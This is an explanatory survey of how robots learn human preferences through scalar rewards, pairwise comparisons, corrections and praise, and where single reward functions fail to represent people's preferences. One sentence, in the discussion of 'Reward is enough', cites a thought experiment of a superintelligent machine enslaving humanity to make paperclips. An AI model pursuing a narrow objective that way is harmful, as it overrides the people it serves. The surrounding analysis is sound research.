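# Scalar rewards and richer preference models in human-robot interaction

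## How robots learn what people want from rewards and comparisons

Human-robot interaction studies robots that work with or near people. A recurring problem in the field is how a robot can learn the way a particular person wants a job done. The usual method is reward learning, in which the robot treats what people show it, tell it or do to it as evidence about a reward function. This function assigns a number to each thing the robot might do, and the robot then acts to make the total large. The reward is scalar, meaning that it is a single number rather than a list of numbers for separate criteria.

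A robot arm carrying a full cup of coffee across a kitchen might pass a hot stove, an open laptop and a person sitting at the table. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) ran experiments on two similar scenes in *Asking Smarter Questions*. One had a coffee cup, a laptop and a person, and the other had a utensil, a stove and a person.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. A state describes one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup and the person. An action is what the robot does next, here a small movement of the joints. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, from counter to table. The reward function scores each step, and the return is the sum of those scores over a run.

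*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition, in which later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a spill ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as a spill now. For short arm movements, researchers often drop the discount and add up the rewards.

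### A reward built from weights

The most common reward function in this literature is a weighted sum. The designer picks features, which are measurable aspects of the movement, and each feature gets a weight. Suppose each route through the kitchen is scored on four features, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Route A stays far from the person but passes close to the laptop. Route B does the reverse.

| Feature | Weight | Route A | Route B |
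|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance from the stove | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clearance from the laptop | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Clearance from the person | 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Cup held upright | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Return** | | **7.6** | **6.6** |

Route A's return is 2×0.5 + 1×0.3 + 3×0.9 + 4×0.9 = 7.6, so the robot takes route A. A user with an expensive laptop and quick reflexes might swap two of the weights, giving 3 to the laptop and 1 to the person. The returns then become 6.4 for route A and 7.4 for route B, so the robot takes route B. These two users differ only in their weights. The designer chooses the features, and if the designer leaves one out, such as motor noise, no choice of weights can account for it.

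A weighted sum also fixes the rate at which the robot trades one feature for another. With the weights in the table, the robot will give up as much as three units of laptop clearance to gain one unit of person clearance, in any kitchen and regardless of how much clearance each already has. This is a strong assumption about people's preferences, and designers can easily make it without noticing.

### Reading a choice between two routes

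It is hard to get a reward function's weights directly from people, who struggle to say how much numerical reward a movement deserves and to steer an arm with many joints through the movement they have in mind. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) gave both difficulties as their reason for asking people to do something easier. The robot shows a person two trajectories, and the person picks one.

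People do not always pick the trajectory that suits them better, particularly when the two are close. Learning from comparisons therefore needs a model of how answers relate to rewards, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the return of route A. Then

$$P(\text{person picks } A) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

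The probability depends only on the gap between the returns. It is 50% for a gap of 0, $1/(1 + 0.368)$, or 73%, for a gap of 1, as in the table, and $1/(1 + 0.135)$, or 88%, for a gap of 2. If the robot asked the first user to choose between routes A and B a hundred times, the model predicts about 73 answers of A and 27 of B, with the 27 treated as noise. Researchers call this model noisy rationality. It assumes that a person has a definite reward function, tends to choose the option that scores higher on it, and makes fewer mistakes as the gap between the returns grows.

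Many versions of the formula multiply the gap by a coefficient, usually written $\beta$, that represents how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ she answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfect consistency. We cannot tell from answers alone whether a person has large weights or has small weights and a high $\beta$, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Merker and colleagues deal with this by capping the overall size of the weights at 1. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes the least, for a person whose choices are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best. This is a reason to use the formula when nothing else is known, but it is not evidence that people behave this way.

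A useful variant adds a third answer, "about equal". *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) models this answer with a smallest noticeable difference $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, which the paper uses in its experiments, if A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts 50% for A, 12% for B and 38% for "about equal". In the paper's simulations, the extra option reduced the number of wrong answers.

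### Demonstrations, pushes and praise

Comparisons are the simplest case of a more general scheme. Jeon and colleagues treat nearly every kind of human input as a noisy choice from a set of options that is often unstated. To use a new kind of input, the designer has to specify what the person could have done instead and which robot trajectory each option stands for. The same exponential formula then applies.

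A person giving a demonstration chooses from all the trajectories she could have shown. If she guides the arm wide of the stove, she rejects every route near it, so one demonstration can provide far more information than one comparison, which provides at most one bit. But demonstrations fall short of what people want. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes this partly to the difficulty of remote control, the number of joints and the limits of human attention.

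A physical correction is a push on the moving arm. Older controllers treated the push as a disturbance: the arm gave way, then returned to its plan. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat it as information instead. Their method spreads the push smoothly along the rest of the planned path, which yields the trajectory the person presumably intended, and then shifts each weight in proportion to the change in its feature:

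$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} + \alpha \times (\text{features of intended path} - \text{features of planned path}).$$

Say the arm is on route B and the person pushes it away from herself, raising her clearance from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowering the laptop's from 0.8 to 0.7. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight on the person rises by 0.3 and the weight on the laptop falls by 0.1. The second change may be an accident, since she was probably not thinking about the laptop. Losey and colleagues therefore also built a version that updates only the weight on the feature the person most likely meant to change.

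Evaluative feedback is praise, blame or a score that a person gives while watching the robot. It can be read as the reward itself or as a judgement of where the action will lead. Zhang and colleagues place TAMER under the second interpretation. In this method, the robot learns to predict the person's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. Jeon and colleagues propose interpreting punishment as a preference for the trajectory the person had expected over the one she saw. A robot can learn different behaviour from the same feedback depending on how it is read, which makes evaluative feedback the hardest of the four inputs to interpret.

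If a robot treats every human input as evidence about the same reward function, it can combine the inputs by multiplying their probabilities. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), also assume a shared reward function, but they train one reward model to score whatever the human provided above nearby alternatives.

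### One round of questions

The standard procedure for learning from comparisons is a loop, and a single pass through it needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose the robot is considering just two candidates for the user's weights, the person-first set in the table and the laptop-first set with the 3 and the 1 swapped. It starts with a prior, its belief before any answers, of 50% on each. (Real systems spread the belief over a continuous range of weights and approximate it with samples.)

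Next, the robot chooses two routes for the person to compare. Routes A and B are a reasonable pair because A scores 1 higher than B under the first candidate and 1 lower under the second. The person's answer is expected to provide 0.16 bits of information. A pair with a gap of 2 in opposite directions would provide 0.47 bits, and a pair of identical routes would provide none.

The user picks A. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability of that answer under that candidate, 0.73 and 0.27, and rescales, so the belief in person-first weights rises from 50% to 73%. This new belief becomes the prior for the next question. A second answer of the same kind raises it to 88%, and an opposite third answer would lower it back to 73%.

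Choosing a useful question is difficult. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. If it splits the range in half, it asks the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph. No human can tell these apart, so the answer is useless. An earlier selection rule, volume removal, has a worse flaw. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options is among its optimal solutions. Their own rule subtracts the person's expected uncertainty about the answer from the robot's, so it favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can easily give. Participants in their studies, 15 with simulated tasks and 12 with a real arm, rated the resulting questions as easier. Under the same framework, the robot stops asking when the best remaining question would burden the user more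 than its information is worth.

Basing the robot's prior on demonstrations usually helps, but the prior then reflects any mistakes in them. Someone who concentrates on the laptop while guiding the arm may pay little attention to how close the arm comes to her, and the robot will then be confidently wrong about that feature. Merker and colleagues keep the demonstrated belief for features the teacher handled well, flatten it for those she neglected, and move it towards zero for irrelevant objects such as an apple on the table. In simulation, this adjusted prior outperformed the standard one by 13% after five questions.

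They also ran the coffee task with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task, and the corrected prior again recovered the reward better. Telling people which feature the robot was unsure about also improved recovery. But the experimenters had told participants the four objectives and shown them three example trajectories chosen under the correct reward. The study therefore measures how well the loop recovers a weighted sum that people have been asked to adopt, and was not designed to test whether their own preferences are a weighted sum.

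### Why one function became the standard

A single reward function is practical because it is compact. Four numbers describe the user in the kitchen, a designer can read them, and the robot needs few answers to learn them. In another study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people trained a real arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the second robot did the task better, but they did not find it easier to train, and each question took about 45 seconds to generate. More flexible reward functions need more comparisons. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) write that neural-network rewards usually require tens of thousands, far more than a household is likely to answer.

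Planning software can also use the learned weights directly. A trajectory optimiser searches for the path with the highest return under those weights, and when a push changes them halfway through a task, the arm replans the remainder. The new weights also affect parts of the task the person didn't correct, which would not happen if the robot had only stored the corrected path. In an example from Losey and colleagues, when a person pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot also moves closer to the next one.

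Researchers still use comparisons and scalar rewards. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık writes that large general-purpose robot models still need hundreds of expert demonstrations for each new task, and proposes comparisons as feedback that ordinary users can give. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model to make the comparisons for a simulated arm, and fits the reward in two ways, one of which uses the Bradley-Terry model. *MAPL* (2026), a method for walking robots, handles several objectives but still starts from a framework in which preference labels train a model with a scalar output.

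The loop returns weights even if none of the candidates fits the person, because Bayes' rule divides belief among the available candidates and favours the least bad. For example, a user might pick route A when the cup is full and route B when it is empty. If the robot's features leave out how full the cup is, it will treat her choices as contradictory answers to the same question and attribute them to noise, although she has been consistent. It would make the same mistake if two people who share the kitchen disagreed about the laptop, and perhaps if one person cared about both burns and spills but had no fixed rate of exchange between them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot that adapts using a wrong model of the human can end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

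A designer can keep a single reward function and accept some of these limitations, or model the criteria, situations or people separately. Separate models need more data. For example, four weights for each of three situations makes twelve numbers to estimate, and the robot still has to learn them from a user who was willing to answer fifteen questions.

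## What a single reward function can and cannot represent

A designer who gives a robot one reward function to learn, built from weighted features, has settled five questions about the user without asking her:

1. She can rank the robot's behaviours without going round in a circle.
2. A run is worth the sum of its steps.
3. She trades features against each other at a fixed rate.
4. Her reward function is the same in every situation.
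5. Everyone else who uses the robot has the same one.

A designer can drop some of these assumptions and keep the others. For example, a neural network that scores each state has no fixed rate of exchange, but the robot still adds up the scores over the run. Context models let the reward function change with the situation, and mixture models let it differ between people. The assumptions about ranking, summing and fixed rates can fail even for one person in one unchanging kitchen, as both theorems and examples show.

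### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a user scores three routes from 1 to 3 on speed, quietness and clearance. Route X gets (3, 2, 1), route Y gets (2, 1, 3) and route Z gets (1, 3, 2). She prefers whichever of two routes scores higher on more criteria. X beats Y on speed and quietness, Y beats Z on speed and clearance, and Z beats X on quietness and clearance.

A reward function that matched her answers would need $R(X) > R(Y) > R(Z) > R(X)$, which is impossible. If the robot asks about each pair equally often and fits a Bradley-Terry model, the best fit gives all three routes the same reward. It then predicts 50% for every pair, as if she were guessing, even though she answers the same way every time.

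It is unclear whether a designer should want to represent her circular preferences among routes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) rules out such preferences by assumption, on the grounds that no coherent goal contains them. A robot that always switched to a route she preferred to its current one would never stop switching. But she needs to notice that her preferences are circular, because otherwise the robot will keep using meaningless weights.

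Ranking also requires that a user can compare any two options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that treating reward as a full account of goals means giving up incomparable goals. An "about equal" button doesn't capture incomparability. If a user finds two routes equally good, a slight improvement to one should make her prefer it. But if one route puts her child at risk and the other an heirloom, and she cannot weigh those risks against each other, a slight improvement to either route may still leave her unable to choose.

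### A trip that no weights select

An automated wheelchair can make a trip in three ways, each scored on speed and comfort. Speed has a weight of $w$ and comfort has a weight of $1 - w$.

| Trip | Speed | Comfort | Weighted sum | Worst aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | $w$ | 0 |
| Gentle | 0 | 1 | $1 - w$ | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at least 0.5, so the fast trip or the gentle trip always scores higher than the balanced one. But a passenger who judges a trip by its worst aspect always picks the balanced trip. To prefer it over the fast trip, she would need a $w$ below 0.4, and to prefer it over the gentle trip, she would need a $w$ above 0.6. No value of $w$ meets both conditions, so the robot can't find one by asking her more questions.

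Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give a commercial example. A mine owner can send his equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. He prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients, but there may be no pair of mineral prices at which that site earns the most. The mixed site and the balanced trip are both on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one criterion without being worse on another. No weighted sum of the criteria ranks an option highest if it lies in a concave part of that front.

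A designer who knew how this passenger judges trips could add a third feature, the lower of the speed and comfort scores, and put all the weight on it. The balanced trip would then rank first. The failure is therefore limited to weighted sums of the original two features, and a designer can fix it by hand once someone notices it.

### Judging each trip or judging the average

If the wheelchair tosses a coin each morning and goes fast on heads and gently on tails, its trips over a month average (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced trip on both criteria.

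Suppose a coin toss decides whether each trip is painful but on time, or comfortable but late. A passenger with a bad back and a tight schedule, who judges each trip by its worst aspect, scores all of these trips 0 and prefers a balanced trip that scores 0.4. A hospital manager who applies the same rule to the monthly averages scores the coin toss 0.5 and prefers it. They disagree because the passenger applies the rule to each trip before averaging, while the manager applies it afterwards. If $G$ is the list of totals from one run and $u$ is the rule that turns a list into a score, the passenger maximises $E[u(G)]$, the expected scalarised return, and the manager maximises $u(E[G])$, the scalarised expected return.

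Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, illustrate the two kinds of user with a patient who will undergo a treatment once and cares about how her own case turns out, and a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use and delay. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a commuter who drives because the car is quicker on average, despite the occasional day lost to an accident. If $u$ is a weighted sum, applying it before or after averaging gives the same answer, so designers who use only weighted sums don't need to ask which kind of user they have.

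The passenger can still have a single number for each completed trip: 0 for fast, 0 for gentle and 0.4 for balanced. A robot that maximises the expected number will do what she wants. No such numbers exist for the manager, who ranks the coin toss above both of its outcomes. The expected number for the toss is halfway between the numbers for those outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. Equal weights on speed and comfort make the coin toss optimal, but they also make going fast every day optimal, so the robot could do that instead.

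The rule can also be applied in a third place, at every step. Suppose the wheelchair earns (3, 0) on one stretch of corridor and (0, 3) on the next. The trip totals (3, 3), so its worst aspect scores 3, but the worst aspect of each stretch scores 0, and those scores sum to 0. Roijers and colleagues get a similar gap from a rule that penalises distance from an ideal result. A run that reaches the ideal exactly has a penalty of 0 when scored as a whole, but 3.03 when its two steps are scored separately. Scoring each step is right for some harms. Mertens and colleagues use the example of a car hitting things, where injury rises steeply with the force of an impact and many light bumps don't add up to one crash.

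In Mertens and colleagues' main example, harm occurs on several timescales at once. Three workers of different skill rotate through three toxic tasks, and a worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus his skill. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. The most skilled worker (0.75) gets 17.5 a day from the most toxic task (70). That is safe as a daily dose, but if he does the task every day, his total passes 400 on day 23. If the next most skilled worker (0.6) takes over, he gets 28 a day, which exceeds the daily threshold. Measuring harm by the day, by the month or by the long-run average leads to different schedules. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer has to consider all three together, but existing methods don't combine them.

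### When several criteria reduce to one reward

The manager's problem is a small case of a general theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The theorem is about Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier in the run. Nearly all standard learning algorithms assume rewards of this kind.

Take a robot with $k$ separate rewards, $R_1$ to $R_k$, one for each criterion. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ earns on criterion $i$, averaged over runs. A multi-objective rule is any way of ranking policies on the basis of those $k$ averages. Now look for a single Markov reward that puts all policies in the same order, with the robot's states, actions, surroundings and discount unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that if any such reward exists, there are fixed weights for which

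$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + w_2 R_2(s,a) + \dots + w_k R_k(s,a)$$

produces that order too. A rule for combining criteria therefore either amounts to a weighted sum or has no scalar Markov reward at all.

The proof uses counts of how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return under any Markov reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so it is linear in the counts. If two policies have the same totals on every criterion, the rule must rank them equal. The single reward must therefore give the same return whenever the counts change without changing any of the $k$ totals, and the only linear functions with that property are weighted sums of those totals. Skalse and Abate liken their result to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if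 the group is indifferent whenever all its members are.

### Priorities, worst cases and limits

Users express many preferences that aren't weighted sums. Skalse and Abate examine four common rules for combining objectives and find that a scalar reward can represent each one only in degenerate cases.

| Rule | What a user might say | When one reward still works |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | "Safety first, and speed only to break ties" | The lower criteria never matter, or they rank policies exactly as the top one does or exactly in reverse |
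| Worst case | "Judge it by its weakest point" | The same criterion is always the weakest |
| Counting targets | "Meet as many of my targets as you can" | Every policy meets the same targets |
| Constraint | "As fast as possible, with at most one spill in 100 runs" | All policies meet the limit, or none does, or both criteria rank policies alike |

A weighted sum of safety and speed cannot always represent strict priority for safety, because no safety weight is large enough for every case. A policy can act at random some of the time, so the difference in safety between two policies can be arbitrarily small. If speed has a weight of 1 and the policies differ by a full point in speed, the safety weight must exceed 1,000 when they differ in safety by a thousandth, and a million when they differ by a millionth. This limit matters less in practice. If the robot chooses among a short list of routes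 whose safety scores go up in steps of 0.1, and speed runs from 0 to 1, any safety weight above 10 reproduces strict priority exactly.

A single reward function can also fail to represent a constraint, and this failure is easier to run into. Suppose a robot can carry coffee by rushing (20 seconds, spills on 2% of runs), going steadily (30 seconds, 1%) or crawling (60 seconds, no spills). The user wants the fastest delivery that spills on no more than 1% of runs, so she prefers going steadily to rushing. Now suppose the robot has to crawl on half its runs. Rushing on the rest averages 40 seconds with 1% spills, while going steadily on the rest averages 45 seconds with 0.5%. Both are within her limit, so she now prefers rushing because it's faster. Expected reward can't represent this reversal, because the crawling runs add the same amount to both options. Bowling and colleagues use an example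 with the same structure to show that constrained problems break independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change which of them a person prefers.

A designer can write "Never come within 30 cm of me" as a penalty at each step where the arm is too close, because the rule applies to single moments. Such a penalty can't express a limit on how often something happens across many runs, because no single run can violate that limit.

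### Risk, and keeping the way back open

The theorem about weighted sums covers people who judge averages. A second theorem by Skalse and Abate applies to people who judge each run, even if they use only one criterion.

Many people would choose a policy that reliably earns 5 over one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists usually model such caution by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, to the outcome. With the square root, the sure 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no new reward function can have a return equal to the square root of the old one when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus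 another constant. That excludes the square root, the logarithm and every other standard model of risk aversion.

A Markov reward does not depend on how much reward the run has already earned. Under a square-root utility, the value of each unit does depend on that total, since the first unit adds 1 and the fifth adds about 0.24.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that "all conceivable runs" is a strong condition. In a particular environment, most sequences of states can't occur, and if each state can be reached in only one way, the designer can attach any score to the end of each path. But the designer then needs a detailed map of the environment, and the reward stops working when the environment changes.

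The same trouble affects instructions about what the robot could do. "Always be able to return to the start" requires the robot to avoid places it can't get back from, whether or not it ever goes back, and those places depend on the layout of the room. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. They show that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one known environment, but no single reward can express a nontrivial one in every environment. The designer of a home robot would have to list every dead end by hand, and do it again whenever someone moved a sofa. Skalse and Abate suggest having the robot learn a separate estimate of how easily it can get back from each state and use that in its reward, but they only sketch the method without building it.

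In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found the same pattern for ordinary tasks. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward tuned in a simulator may therefore need rewriting for the kitchen, even if the user's wishes are the same in both.

### Is reward enough?

These results build on an older argument about the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

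In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton (2021), propose a different and bolder claim, that maximising reward in a rich enough world is sufficient to produce intelligence. They warn in a footnote against confusing the two claims. One example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection. To do well, it would need perception to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, language to predict a mess from conversation, and social skill to get young children to make less mess. They also cite AlphaZero, whose only reward in Go was for winning or losing at the end, but which still came up with new opening sequences. In passing, they say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-seeking or risk-averse attitudes, and that human feedback can supply a reward for goals nobody can define in advance.

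In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that the reward should be a list of numbers. They concede that a single number may suffice for acquiring knowledge and for imitation. But they object that weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front, that no scalar can represent the strict priority of one objective over another, and that animals have no single overriding objective. Hunger, thirst and pain have separate mechanisms in the body, and the value the brain puts on food rises and falls with hunger. They also think scalar rewards are dangerous in powerful systems. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that develops wide-ranging abilities in order to collect round pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues note that this closely resembles a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

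The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues say that many different rewards would produce similar abilities, so the choice of reward hardly matters to their argument. But it matters a great deal to the person who lives with the robot. For example, a reward for cleanliness might produce a very capable kitchen robot that nags the children. Vamplew and colleagues move rather quickly from the limits of weighted sums to the limits of scalar rewards in general. Skalse and Abate's theorem later closed most of that gap for cases where the reward is Markov and people judge the robot by its average results.

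For someone choosing a model for a robot, the most useful argument from Vamplew and colleagues is that users change their minds. If a user decides that comfort now matters more, a robot that has learned only a combined score has to learn again, while one that has tracked speed and comfort separately can learn policies for several trade-offs in advance and switch at once. It can also tell the user what it gave up on one criterion to gain on another. These advantages hold even if the user's preferences are a weighted sum. The biological argument is weaker here because a robot doesn't have to work like an animal.

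### Writing the reward to fit the behaviour

Defenders of scalar reward can reply that a designer who knows which behaviour she wants can write a reward that produces it. If the desired policy is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, she can give a reward of 0 when the robot takes that action and −1 when it takes any other. The desired policy is then the only one that never receives a negative reward, whatever her reasons for wanting it. Skalse and Abate include this proof in an appendix, and Silver and colleagues make the same observation in a sentence.

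The construction also handles the wheelchair example. Mertens and colleagues note that if the features are "the robot is in state 1", "the robot is in state 2" and so on, every reward that depends on the state is a weighted sum of them. This requires a weight for every state, so a robot with 10,000 states has to learn 10,000 weights from a person who might answer fifteen questions.

Skalse and Abate further object that real robots seldom find the best policy, so they define a task as a full ranking of policies. A reward of 0 and −1 identifies the best policy but treats a harmless detour and a collision as equally bad, and a robot that falls slightly short of the optimum could do either. The designer also can't write this reward until she knows what the user wants, which is what reward learning is meant to find out.

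Abel and colleagues studied tasks where more than one policy is acceptable. Suppose a robot puts away the cups and then the plates, and the user wants them on different shelves but doesn't mind which goes where. The robot can put the cups on the left and the plates on the right, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal under a Markov reward, the left shelf must be as good as the right for cups, and likewise for plates. Then putting everything on the left is also optimal, even though the user wanted the cups and plates kept apart. "Always move in the same direction" fails similarly, because if every acceptable policy is optimal, so is following one in some places and another elsewhere, which makes the robot turn.

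To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are weak evidence about the tasks people give to robots, but they show that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples. More sets had a suitable reward when acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value, as long as each beat every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It needs a complete model of the environment, which designers usually have for a simulator but rarely for a home.

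Another option is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a list of Markov rewards can specify any set of deterministic policies, including the pair that separates the cups from the plates.

### Giving the robot a memory

A simpler fix for the shelf example is to include where the robot put the cups in its state. A reward of 1 for putting the plates on the other shelf then represents exactly what the user asked for.

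Bowling and colleagues worked out how far this kind of repair goes. They start from preferences over histories, which are complete records of what the robot observed and did, and over gambles between histories. They then impose the four classical axioms of expected utility. The person can compare any two options (completeness), her preferences have no circles (transitivity), mixing in a common alternative changes nothing (independence), and for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). These four are enough to guarantee a scalar reward, provided that it may depend on the whole history. If $u(h)$ is how good history $h$ is, the robot receives at each step $t$ the change

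$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h).$$

Over a run, these changes add up to the value of the complete history minus the value of the empty one. In the corridor example, the worst aspect of the trip so far is 0 after the first stretch and 3 after the second, so the rewards are 0 and 3. Their total is 3, the value the passenger cares about.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal indifference. Roughly, under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink a person's preference between them, by a discount factor that depends on the step, but may not reverse it. The user's preferences in the shelf example violate this axiom. She wants the plates on the right once the cups have gone left, and on the left once the cups have gone right, and no discount factor can reverse a preference. A Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold. The paper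 settles the reward hypothesis in the sense that it gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true, but it leaves open whether people's goals meet them.

A single reward can also represent some forms of caution if the robot has memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a robot first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first number, its total is always 1. A user who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the steady total, but the robot can guarantee that total only if it remembers the first number. Once the robot's state includes that number, an ordinary reward can produce the behaviour.

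A reward machine is a standard tool for giving a reward function just enough memory. *Reward Machines* (2020) defines it as a small diagram of stages. Events move the machine from one stage to the next as the robot acts, and the reward depends on both the stage and what the robot does. In one example, the robot earns 1 for reaching an office, but breaking a decoration on the way ends the run with no reward. In another, from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), it earns 1 for bringing gold to market and 1.1 for platinum. Ordinary learning algorithms work if the state includes the stage. A machine with a fixed number of stages can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room. The original kind also can't represent noisy rewards, so the 2025 paper extends it.

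Adding memory increases the number of states. If the wheelchair has to remember its totals for speed and comfort at ten levels each, it has a hundred times as many states to learn about, and Roijers and colleagues warn that this growth can make a problem intractable. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that Markov rewards have historically been used less for what they can express than for how easy they make computation, since planning and learning algorithms can work backwards from one step to the next. A designer who adds memory gradually loses that ease.

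Some preferences can't be represented by a single reward function, even one that depends on the robot's whole history. A history-dependent reward requires preferences to satisfy independence, transitivity and completeness. The hospital manager's preferences violate independence, as do those of the user with a 1% limit on spills. The preferences of the user who counts wins violate transitivity, and those of someone who can't weigh her child's safety against an heirloom violate completeness. For the manager and the spill limit, the designer has to keep the criteria separate and apply the user's rule to the average of each.

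## What people mean when they reward or punish a robot

A user's feedback can look inconsistent either because no reward function fits her preferences or because the robot misinterprets the feedback. Misinterpretation is easier to fix, so a designer should rule it out before building a richer preference model. The risk of misinterpretation is greatest with evaluative feedback, such as praise and blame.

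Suppose a user watches the arm carry her coffee past the stove and presses a button marked +1. She could mean any of these things:

| What she means | What the robot should learn |
|---|---|
| "Have a point" | To do whatever earns the most presses in the long run |
| "That was the right move" | To make the same move whenever it is in the same position |
| "That's better than usual" | To make the move more often, and to expect less praise as it becomes a habit |
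| "Go for the mug next" | Something about an action it hasn't taken yet |
| "That's a good place to be" | That the position is acceptable, however it got there |

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes the first reading, but most of the evidence favours the others. That evidence comes from studies of when people give feedback and how their feedback changes as the learner improves.

### Praise for what comes next

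Early teachable robots and game characters mostly treated human praise like any other reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether people's praise suited the algorithms by asking 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. Teachers could only send Sophie a number between −1 and 1 with the mouse. They earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then make alone. Of the 18 teachers, 17 succeeded.

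A teacher could also click on an object to mark a message as being about it. The learning algorithm ignored these clicks, but the researchers recorded them as evidence of what the teacher meant. Although the instructions described every message as feedback, for eight teachers, fewer than half of the marked messages were about the object Sophie had last used. In the clearest cases, Sophie was facing the shelf and the teacher praised an empty bowl or tray sitting there. Such praise only makes sense as a hint to pick the object up, and 15 of the 18 teachers gave hints like this. The algorithm treated each hint as feedback on whatever Sophie had just done.

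On average, 69.8% of teachers' rewards were positive, and most teachers leaned that way even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some said they believed Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that, because the algorithm doesn't visibly react to punishment, people may have felt ignored and given up on punishing. The researchers had expected rewards to tail off, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters, apparently because people realised that their feedback was working. Many people also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference.

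Designers can give people a way to offer hints separately from rewards. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified Sophie to accept guidance about the next action, and a second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* applied the same idea to Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels. People scold a child or a dog that is clearly about to misbehave, so a robot that can use feedback on its intentions can learn to avoid an accident without having one first.

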